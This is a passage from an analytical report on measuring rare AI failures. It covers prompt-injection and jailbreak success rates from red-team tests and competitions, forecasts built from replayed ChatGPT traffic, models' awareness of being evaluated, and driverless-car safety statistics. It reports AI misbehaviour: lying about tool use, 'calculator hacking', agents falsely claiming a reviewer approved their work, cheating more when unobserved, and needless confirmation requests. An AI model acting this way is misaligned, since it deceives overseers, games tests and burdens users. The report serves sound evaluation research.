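| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% (15 attempts) | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% (15 attempts) | 1.5% |

All four curves flatten, though rounding alone could explain the flattening for Fable 5.1. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5's single-attempt rate would have predicted that attackers would succeed against almost every target within 100 attempts, but they failed against more than a third.

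The best model from another developer had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most had rates between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's models were tested without their additional protections against hostile instructions, while the others may have had extra safeguards. However, Anthropic's safety classifiers sent 23% of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as they would in actual use. The 1.0% is therefore the rate for the whole service rather than one model.

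### A stronger attacker with the same number of attempts

Gray Swan also built an automated attacker and gave it 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. It had trained this attacker on the same scenarios, but against earlier Claude models. It then trained a second attacker for longer, on a wider range of attacks, and gave it the same number of attempts. The table shows the results with the models' extended reasoning on. Probes are an added safeguard that checks incoming content for planted instructions.

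| Model | First attacker: attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Stronger attacker: attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5 with probes | 0.39% | 11 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 with probes | 2.05% | 18 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

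The first attacker's results vary a lot between scenarios. With a 2.68% success rate, it would have broken nearly all 40 scenarios if they had been equally vulnerable, but it failed to break 13. For Opus 5 with probes, the rate was 0.39%, close to the office agent's 0.5%. The attacker broke 11 scenarios there, compared with about 22 expected if all were equally vulnerable. This suggests that the office agent's curve lies somewhere between the two extremes.

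The stronger attacker raised the success rate against Opus 5 by a factor of 34 and changed the ranking. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the first attacker and more vulnerable against the second, both with probes and without. A count of attempts is therefore an incomplete description of a budget, because preparation matters at least as much. (Every successful attack by the stronger attacker on Fable 5.1 without probes came through a response from the older fallback model. To a customer who has lost files, this makes no difference.)

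Anthropic regards these tests as highly permissive to the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the deployment and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Both points are fair, but they apply less to a widely sold product like the office agent, since an attacker can buy a copy and practise on their own files.

Results also differ between kinds of work. In 14 scenarios where agents operated a computer through its graphical interface, with 200 attempts each, Opus 5 failed five times, always in the same scenario. VentureBeat reported larger differences for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Attacks on it in a coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts, but in a graphical interface the success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. Safeguards reduced the rate after 200 attempts to 57.1%.

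*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that defences with low failure rates on fixed sets of attacks often failed when tested by attackers who adapted to them.

### Public competitions

Competitions bring in many more people than a developer could hire. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes one in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models by planting hostile instructions in content the models read. They succeeded 8,648 times (3.2% of attempts) across 41 scenarios. The models' failure rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

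Opus 4.5 thus had a failure rate of 0.5% in the competition and 4.7% on the benchmark in the earlier table. Much of the difference probably comes from which attempts are counted. A competition counts every attempt, including beginners' first tries and attacks that had no chance of working, while a benchmark built from strong attacks leaves most of these out. Adding 100,000 hopeless attempts would lower any model's measured failure rate without making the model harder to attack.

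*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier and larger competition, in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. The researchers then tested models on a selected subset of the competition's attacks and measured the share of harmful behaviours they could produce with 1, 10 and 100 queries. For most models, the share was close to 100% within ten queries, far above the average success rate per attempt in the competition. The attacks also worked on two models that had not been in the competition.

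Attacks do not always transfer easily from one model to another. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that succeeded against Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, but did not work on any of the closed models. An attacker with access to one model may therefore have to develop new attacks for another.

### Hours of expert work

The UK's AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts need to get past a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports a 40-fold difference in the effort required. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested.

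*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the institute's red team, reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours in six months. Within a single model, it took about five hours for a narrow category of biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Models with downloadable parameters were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and Davies attributes the progress to developers' investment in safeguards.

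The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team still managed to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, in about six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that when the institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on all the malicious cyber queries OpenAI had provided.

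A universal jailbreak makes success on different targets strongly dependent. If 1,000 harmful requests each took six hours to get through, the total would be 6,000 hours. With a universal jailbreak, the first takes six hours and the other 999 take almost no time. The attacker's success rate then jumps from hardly any targets to nearly all of them, so an average taken before the jump is of little use for predicting the rate after it.

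### Worst cases with and without a budget

The worst case over all inputs is the highest elicitation probability of any input. The institute's results suggest that this is close to 100% for every current model on some kinds of harm. This figure is probably correct, but a developer can't use it to judge whether a new safeguard helped, because a model that experts need seven hours to break gets the same score as one they can break in ten minutes.

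A budget-limited worst case is the highest chance of success for any attacker who spends no more than a stated amount of time or money. Evaluators choose this limit, as they do the radius of a distance-based bound, but it is easier to judge whether anyone would spend seven hours, or $10,000, to destroy a company's archive than whether a given radius is reasonable.

Testing can only give a lower bound on this worst case, because a better attacker with the same resources may exist. With 200 attempts, Gray Swan's second attacker did far more damage than its first. A test may also understate the worst case if its attackers have less to gain than real ones. First prize in Nasr and colleagues' competition was $8,000, and some criminals and governments would have much more to gain.

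A defender can also reduce the attacker's budget. Suppose each attempt on the office agent has a 0.5% chance of success and a separate 2% chance of getting the attacker permanently blocked, and otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance of succeeding before being blocked is

0.5 / (0.5 + 2) = 20%

This is much better than an agent that almost certainly fails after 1,000 attempts, even though the agent itself is no more resistant. The benefit disappears if a blocked attacker can open a new account.

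### What a failed search shows

Anthropic's system card includes several searches that found little. One outside company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce working exploits for publicly known software vulnerabilities. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Another company, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that could serve as a weapon.

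Under the 3/n rule, 6,500 unsuccessful requests would give an upper limit of 0.05% per request. But testers use what they learn from one response to write the next request, so the requests were not independent trials from a known distribution. Hours of work may be a better unit. If the team found jailbreaks at a constant average rate, 74 hours without one would give a 95% upper limit of one jailbreak every 25 hours.

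That is a weak limit when attackers have much more time than the testers. Suppose the true rate is one jailbreak per 1,000 hours. A 74-hour test would find no jailbreaks 93% of the time, while attackers who together spent 10,000 hours would expect to find about ten. The assumption of a constant rate may also be too optimistic, because people tend to get better at attacking a system as they learn about it.

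The failure rate also depends on what counts as a success for the attacker. In four of Trajectory Labs' sessions, the testers obtained an exploit with help from a second, less capable AI model. Anthropic expects that weaker models would produce comparable results on their own, in which case Fable 5.1 added little. But an evaluator measuring whether an attacker with several models could obtain an exploit would have to count these sessions as successes.

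Finding no failures on a fixed set of attacks also does not put an upper limit on the failure rate against new attacks. With its strongest safeguards, Fable 5.1 resisted all ten attempts in each of 110 web-browsing environments, but the testers had developed these attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. If the attempts were independent, 1,100 attempts without a failure would give an upper limit of 0.27% on the failure rate for these attacks. If the attacks in each environment either always succeeded or never did, there would be only 110 independent results and the limit would be 2.7%.

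A failed search is still useful evidence. If skilled testers with generous access fail for 74 hours, an attacker with less skill and access is unlikely to succeed in an afternoon. The result becomes less relevant when the developer changes the system. By November 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, which blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that the company considers the safeguards as strong as before. That may well be true, but the 74 hours of testing can't establish it because they were spent on Fable 5.1.

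### Why past attacks are a weak guide

Developers fix many of the weaknesses that testers find. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from the AI Security Institute and responded with product fixes, changes to enforcement and further training of its classifiers. An attack success rate measured before such fixes is out of date.

Attackers' tools are also improving. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network the institute had built for testing AI hacking. The test measured the models' hacking ability, not their resistance to attack. But if AI can do more of an attacker's work, a safeguard that takes a human expert seven hours to defeat may soon take much less time.

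The number of attacks also depends on how often they succeed. Suppose an attempt on the office agent costs $1 and a success is worth $100. At a success rate of 0.5%, an attempt returns 50 cents on average, so attackers lose money and most stay away. If someone finds a method that works 5% of the time, the average return rises to $5 and attacking becomes profitable. Last year's 0.1% share of hostile content may have been low only because attacks then seldom worked.

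The share of tasks with hostile content and the attack success rate can therefore rise together. The evaluator's upper rate of 29 failures per 100,000 tasks included 25 from hostile content, assuming a 5% share and the old success rate. If the new method also raises the success rate to 5%, those 25 failures become 250. Similarly, a safeguard that halves the success rate may reduce losses by more than half if some attackers give up. But they may instead move to another company's product, and they could return to the office agent if a rival improves its safeguard.

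## Forecasts from replayed user traffic

Most users of an AI product are not attacking it, and their requests next month will probably resemble last month's. A developer with records of past conversations can replay them with a new model before release, count the failures and treat the result as a forecast. OpenAI has done this for ChatGPT and then checked the forecasts against real use, which also measured how much the traffic had shifted.

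### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's method, which has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Let the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
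4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and use its rate among the new replies as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The forecast therefore combines the old model's P(x) with the new model's q(x). It will be wrong if users change what they ask, or if the new model behaves differently in the simulation than in the product.

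The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate speech or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine concern deception, such as inventing the results of a tool. GPT-5 graded the replies. The sample left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so readers can infer little from the forecasts about those kinds of use.

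### Accuracy of the forecasts

OpenAI already had a safety test for nine of the harmful-content categories, made of real prompts that had caused failures. Williams and colleagues compared each model with its predecessor in these nine categories and found 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13, and the older test in seven. Three of the older test's six misses were on extremist content, where it had shown no difference between the models. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the older test nine times, which is little better than guessing.

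Across 60 combinations of category and model, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be about 15 or 6.7 times in 100,000.

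These figures are less impressive than they look. Some categories are over 100 times as common as others, so any method that separates common categories from rare ones will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates, and the median error is about 1.5 for both.

### The no-change forecast

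Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this no-change forecast. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for three categories where the simulation did better and three where it did worse.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
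| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The scoring rule gives common behaviours the most weight, so a few categories determine the result. The simulation does worse on fabricated facts by almost exactly as much as it does better on lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference. The result is better described as inconclusive than as proof that the two forecasts are equally good.

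The simulation was more accurate than a no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in three of the nine that changed less. OpenAI stresses the first group because large changes matter most for a release decision. That is reasonable, but the comparison in this group favours the simulation, since a no-change forecast is by definition off by a factor of at least 1.5 in every category. An evaluator also cannot know before release which categories will change this much.

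The worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast implied that the problem had almost disappeared, but its rate more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast. OpenAI's shorter account says only that the largest errors can be "roughly 10x larger". If that means ten times the median error, the largest errors would be about a factor of 15, which roughly agrees with the measured 21.

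They also differ on when OpenAI made the forecasts. The shorter account calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts preregistered. According to the paper, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, and replaced them on 20 April after improving the simulation. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so the team made the final forecasts without knowing the outcome, though not all of them before release. The team later corrected two mistakes in the baselines that had made the simulation look better. After the corrections, the simulation still beat the older safety test (p = 0.047), but the paper does not count this as confirmation because the team had already seen the results.

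The search for new misbehaviour may be more useful than the forecasts. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated audit of the simulated replies would have revealed it before release, although this is only one, fairly common behaviour and the researchers ran the audit in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. The researchers conclude that any new type of misalignment must occur at a rate below about 2.9 per 100,000, assuming that the audit detects every type that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

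### Separating the two sources of error

Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could replay its own conversations as well as GPT-5.2's, and so find out how much each source of error contributed. Write A for GPT-5.4's failure rate when it replays GPT-5.2's conversations, B for its rate when it replays its own, and C for its real rate. The forecast is A, and its error is

A / C = (A / B) · (B / C)

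The ratio A/B measures the effect of the shift in traffic, because the two simulations it compares differ only in their conversations. B/C compares a simulation with reality on the same traffic, so it measures how faithfully the simulation reproduces the product. The two errors can cancel, so if A/B is 0.5 and B/C is 2, the forecast is exactly right by luck.

Williams and colleagues found that the simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was that they had generated the replies with different software from the live product, which they say they have since fixed. The published forecasts do not show how much the fix helped.

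Traffic also shifts between releases. The median variation in weekly rates within a model's deployment was greater than the median change from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Some of the weekly variation may be due to OpenAI changing the model's standing instructions rather than to changes in what users did. The researchers had sampled from long periods to cover seasonal changes, but now think that the most recent weeks would have given better forecasts.

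### Using the measured shift to set a range

The factor of 2.5 is the kind of evidence that evaluators lacked when choosing a radius for distance-based bounds. An evaluator of an ordinary chat product could multiply and divide each forecast by 2.5 and report the result as a range. This seems a sensible starting point, but the factor comes from one change of model. If errors in a future release came from the same distribution as these 20, the error for a new category would exceed the largest of them about one time in 21. But all 20 reflect the same change in traffic, so they are closer to one observation than to 20. Until the repaired simulation has its own track record, the range should also allow for errors like the one on calculator hacking.

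The factor is also only a lower bound on how far the traffic moved. If a shift makes a failure 2.5 times as common, the largest likelihood ratio between the new and old traffic is at least 2.5. It could be far higher, because other inputs may have become 100 times as common without affecting any of the 20 categories.

For the office agent, dividing and multiplying the nominal rate of 1.08 failures per 100,000 tasks by 2.5 gives a range of 0.43 to 2.7. The factor of 2.5 was calibrated on ordinary chat, and the range is too narrow to include the two changes that worried the evaluator most. The rate is 4.5 with the launch of new tools and 25.6 under the attack campaign.

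New tools are a problem for this method because no past conversation includes them. Users also give more capable models longer and harder tasks, which lead to situations absent from the old traffic. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that the method works when a model's capabilities change suddenly. OpenAI paused internal use of one long-running model after incidents during that use, then built tests from the failures. It argues that an evaluation is most useful when it matches both the distribution and the length of real runs.

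Replayed traffic also doesn't capture how attackers would adapt to a new model. They wrote the messages in last month's logs in response to last month's model, and a replay stops after regenerating a single reply. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve OpenAI's forecasts for ordinary misbehaviour, but it might still make a difference for someone who is searching for a weakness.

Rare failures don't appear in the sample. OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The office agent's nominal failure rate is about twice that threshold, but a replay of 200,000 past tasks would include only about 200 with hostile content, and the agent would fail on about one of them. The researchers suggest over-sampling dangerous conversations and correcting the estimate for this. That could help with failures that old conversations can trigger,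 but not with those that depend on new tools.

### Replaying the work of agents

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their next step depends on files, websites and programs that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the response to each action. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex.

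The simulated responses were unconvincing at first. When GPT-5.4 saw a real continuation and a simulated one side by side, it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. With the improved simulator, GPT-5.4 made the same mistake 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

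Replaying GPT-5.4's own tasks also gave misbehaviour rates close to the real ones. This is good evidence about the environment, but the test involved no new model and no change in traffic. The team also made forecasts for GPT-5.5 and found it more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but did not publish a comparison with GPT-5.5's real rates. The method has nevertheless remained in use, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section of forecasts from replayed Codex traffic.

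The office agent's evaluator could replay tasks in the same way, since deleting a simulated folder harms nobody. But a deletion counts as a failure only if the folder was the only copy. If the simulator adds a backup that the customer never had, the evaluator will miss the failure.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot access its logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests whether they could use WildChat instead. This public dataset contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, when its creators gave people free access to older ChatGPT models if they agreed to share their chats. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations, regenerated the final reply with each of five recent OpenAI models, and compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates in real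 use.

Although the conversations were two to three years old, the forecasts in Sheahan and Carroll's comparison were within about a factor of three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. The paper by Williams and colleagues gives an average error of 2.44 for WildChat, against 1.75 for recent private traffic. Its WildChat figure differs from Sheahan and Carroll's because they included two more models. Hiding the model's private reasoning from the grader, as an outside auditor would have to, raised the average error on misalignment categories from 2.5 to 3.1 in the paper and from 3.6 to 4.0 in the larger comparison. The two additional models also explain this difference between the sources.

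Forecasts with an error of this size can separate common failures from rare ones, but often can't distinguish between two similar models. Williams and colleagues found that predictions from WildChat about which of two models would do better were correct 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Forecasts from WildChat were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished a job. The errors there were about 37 times larger than in the other 13 categories. This figure and the overall factor of three can't be the same kind of average, because six errors averaging 37 would put the plain average over all 19 categories at about 12 even if the other 13 forecasts were perfect. The 37 is probably a plain average, which one or two enormous errors can dominate, while the factor of three is probably an average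 on a logarithmic scale.

WildChat represents agent use poorly. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. The real rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, where work by agents is much less common than in Codex, so the forecast errors could be even larger for a dedicated agent.

Public data may be improving. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from the public dataset SWE-chat. In about 2% of sessions an agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2% it seriously evaded monitoring, for example by falsely claiming that a reviewing agent had approved its work. A few thousand sessions are enough for a useful estimate of rates this high, but not for failures as rare as the office agent's.

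Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies by how often GPT-5.4 judged their replies misaligned. They compared this ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two were almost identical for the 11 models they shared. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal something that carries over to high-stakes ones, or that Petri's overall scores may also depend mostly on ordinary failures. If the second explanation is right, neither ranking is strong evidence about catastrophic failures.

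### Whether models recognise a test

Another advantage of replaying real conversations is that they don't look like tests. To measure this with GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of the model to judge whether each conversation was real use or an evaluation. They also searched the model's private reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for metagaming, meaning any reasoning about how others oversee or score the model.

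| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Conventional evaluations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judged to be an evaluation | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The conventional evaluations were easy to spot because they had features such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations that the model misclassified as evaluations came from users who were testing its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

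GPT-5.2 is now an old model, and newer ones are more alert to signs of evaluation. Transformer, a news site about AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. A more capable model might also detect signs of a replay that GPT-5.2 missed, such as earlier replies in a style different from the newer model's own.

A model's awareness that it is being tested matters for a failure rate only if it changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, signals inside the model linked its awareness of a test to a specific choice, compared with 32% to 36% for earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't correct the results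 for it.

Some experiments have measured the effect by telling the model it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an environment that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days and used one environment, very tentative. *WARP* covers six models and four sets of tests in which web-browsing agents encounter hostile instructions. On one set, telling the agent that the task was an evaluation lowered the attackers' success rate by 10.9 percentage points, while an unrelated sentence of the same length did not lower it.

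### Worse behaviour in tests than in use

These experiments suggest that tests make models look safer than they are, but OpenAI has found the opposite in its own agents. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. It compared safety evaluations with real situations that called for a similar decision. All six models made the safe choice less often in the evaluations.

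The gap may come from what the model thinks the test is for. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling it the evaluation's true purpose and telling it a false one changed its success rate substantially in opposite directions. The gap was also largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would respect in real work.

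*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* supports this with a different model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the request as a test of its boundaries.

The result for Fable 5.2 also fits this explanation. The added line revealed both that there was a test and that it measured the agent's behaviour, which is a strong hint about the test's purpose.

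The error from awareness can go either way, so an evaluator can't correct for it with a fixed safety margin. If the office agent's true failure rate on hostile content were half the 0.5% seen in trials, the nominal rate would be 0.83 per 100,000 tasks instead of 1.08, and the upper rate would be 16.5 instead of 29. If the true rate were double, the nominal rate would be 1.58 and the upper rate 54. Widening the set of task mixes would not address this uncertainty, because it concerns the failure rate within a class. The evaluator would have to compare the agent's behaviour in trials with its behaviour on similar real tasks, as OpenAI has now begun to do for its own agents.

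## What road mileage shows about automated vehicles

Replaying old conversations is a substitute for waiting to see how a system behaves in use. Driverless cars have the longest public record of any AI application, and that record shows how much one can prove by waiting.

### The 275-million-mile calculation

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than that. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

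That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. Estimating a fatality rate of this size to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would need 400 years to drive. Google's test cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had driven 1.3 million miles by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release, at least for fatalities. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common, so 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to demonstrate safety on that measure.

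By June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the calculation. Waymo says this is still too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatalities. Its figures imply three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, but it does not publish how many were fatal. If none was, the 95% upper confidence limit is 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. With one fatal crash the limit would be 1.75, and with three it would be 2.9.

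### Conservative Bayesian inference

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only a car's mileage. A researcher who reworked it objects, in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that any developer would take precautions that justify some confidence in a vehicle before it reaches the road. A Bayesian analysis can include that confidence, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, and nobody could justify most of the details.

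Zhao, Salako and colleagues avoid this in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) by using conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the least favourable prior consistent with a partial belief.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a car's fatality rate is at most 1 per billion miles, and wants to be 95% sure that it is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million. The least favourable prior has two parts:

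- It puts 90% at exactly 1 per billion. A safer car would be more likely to produce a clean record, so a clean record would be stronger evidence for the claim.
- It puts 10% just above the human rate. A much more dangerous car would probably have killed someone during the test, so a clean record would be stronger evidence against that possibility.

The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is safe enough, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Each clean mile favours the safer car slightly, in proportion to the difference between the two rates. The number of miles n must therefore satisfy

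9 · exp(9.9 × 10⁻⁹ · n) = 19

which gives about 75 million miles.

The Bayesian method needs fewer miles than Kalra and Paddock's, but it doesn't establish the same thing. Their method limits how often an unsafe car would pass the test. A car with a fatality rate just above the human one has a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, but a 44% chance of driving 75 million. The Bayesian method instead calculates how confident this assessor should be in a car that has passed, and the assessor had most of that confidence before the test.

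| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 per billion miles | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 519 million |
| 50% | 297 million |
| 80% | 157 million |
| 90% | 75 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The prior therefore needs at least as much scrutiny as the mileage. NASA's managers were also very confident in the Space Shuttle, and they were wrong. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. This is reasonable, but a rate of 1 per billion miles applies to the whole car, so the evidence must also show that the backup works in the situations where the main system fails.

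The least favourable prior also depends on the question. The prior that gives the highest expected fatality rate after 75 million fatality-free miles puts the 10% at about 1.5 per 100 million miles instead of 1.09. Using that prior for the original claim would give 96% confidence instead of 95%. Zhao and colleagues warn that errors of this kind are always optimistic.

### After a death, and after a long clean run

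A single death greatly increases the mileage required. The least favourable prior now puts the 90% at the lowest rate the assessor considers possible. A car that safe would hardly ever kill anyone, so under this prior a death is strong evidence that the car is unsafe. The choice of minimum rate, which made no difference when there were no deaths, now affects the result. Zhao and colleagues set it at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, to allow for events such as a tyre failing on a highway. With that minimum, the assessor in the example would need about 1.6 billion miles with only one death, 20 times the earlier figure. With a minimum of 10⁻¹⁰, the assessor would need about 500 million.

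The calculations also treat each mile as independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) points out that a sudden change in driving conditions could cause a series of mistakes. It shows that an assessor who allows for this, and starts without enough confidence, can eventually become less confident as miles without a failure accumulate. A very long run without failures may mean that the car is safe, or that it has stayed in conditions where even an unsafe car rarely fails. In some cases, a record with a few failures supports more confidence than one with none.

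### Failures of an unrecorded type

Incomplete records can also mislead an assessor who is trying to be cautious. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that checks a car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, and a log may show that it failed but not how.

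The four theorems give the lowest confidence an assessor can justify that the monitor's total failure probability is below a given limit. Two theorems cover logs that record the type of failure, and two cover logs that don't. In each pair, one theorem is for an assessor who believes the total failure probability has some minimum, and the other is for an assessor who believes each type of failure has its own minimum probability. The least favourable prior always combines an adequate monitor that makes the log as unlikely as possible with an inadequate one that makes it as likely as possible.

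In the numerical example, the assessor is 90% sure that the monitor fails at most 1.09 times in 10 billion decisions. If the log contains no failures, all four theorems require the same number of decisions for 95% confidence. Now suppose the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. The number of further correct decisions needed to restore the lost confidence depends on the log and the prior belief:

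- roughly 10 billion if the log omits the type of failure;
- about 10 trillion if the log gives the type and each type has a minimum probability of 10⁻¹⁵;
- infinitely many if the log gives the type and only the total has a minimum.

The last result follows because the assessor has not ruled out that an adequate monitor never misses a danger. If that is true, a single recorded miss shows that the monitor is inadequate. If the log records only "a failure", the failure might have been a needless intervention, so the monitor could still be adequate. The less detailed log therefore supports more confidence in the same monitor.

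When failures are unlabelled, Salako and Muhammad repeat the calculation for every possible combination of types and report the lowest confidence. Two such failures could be two misses, two needless interventions, or one of each.

The figures are illustrative, and nobody has translated them into crash rates. The theorems also cover missing labels but not wrong ones, and the right label can be hard to determine. When the monitor makes the car brake, analysts can only simulate what would have happened otherwise. An unrecorded failure could distort the assessment even more. The assessor who needed 75 million miles without a death would need more than a billion further miles after a single death, so if that death went unrecorded, the evidence would wrongly appear sufficient.

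### Waymo's injury record

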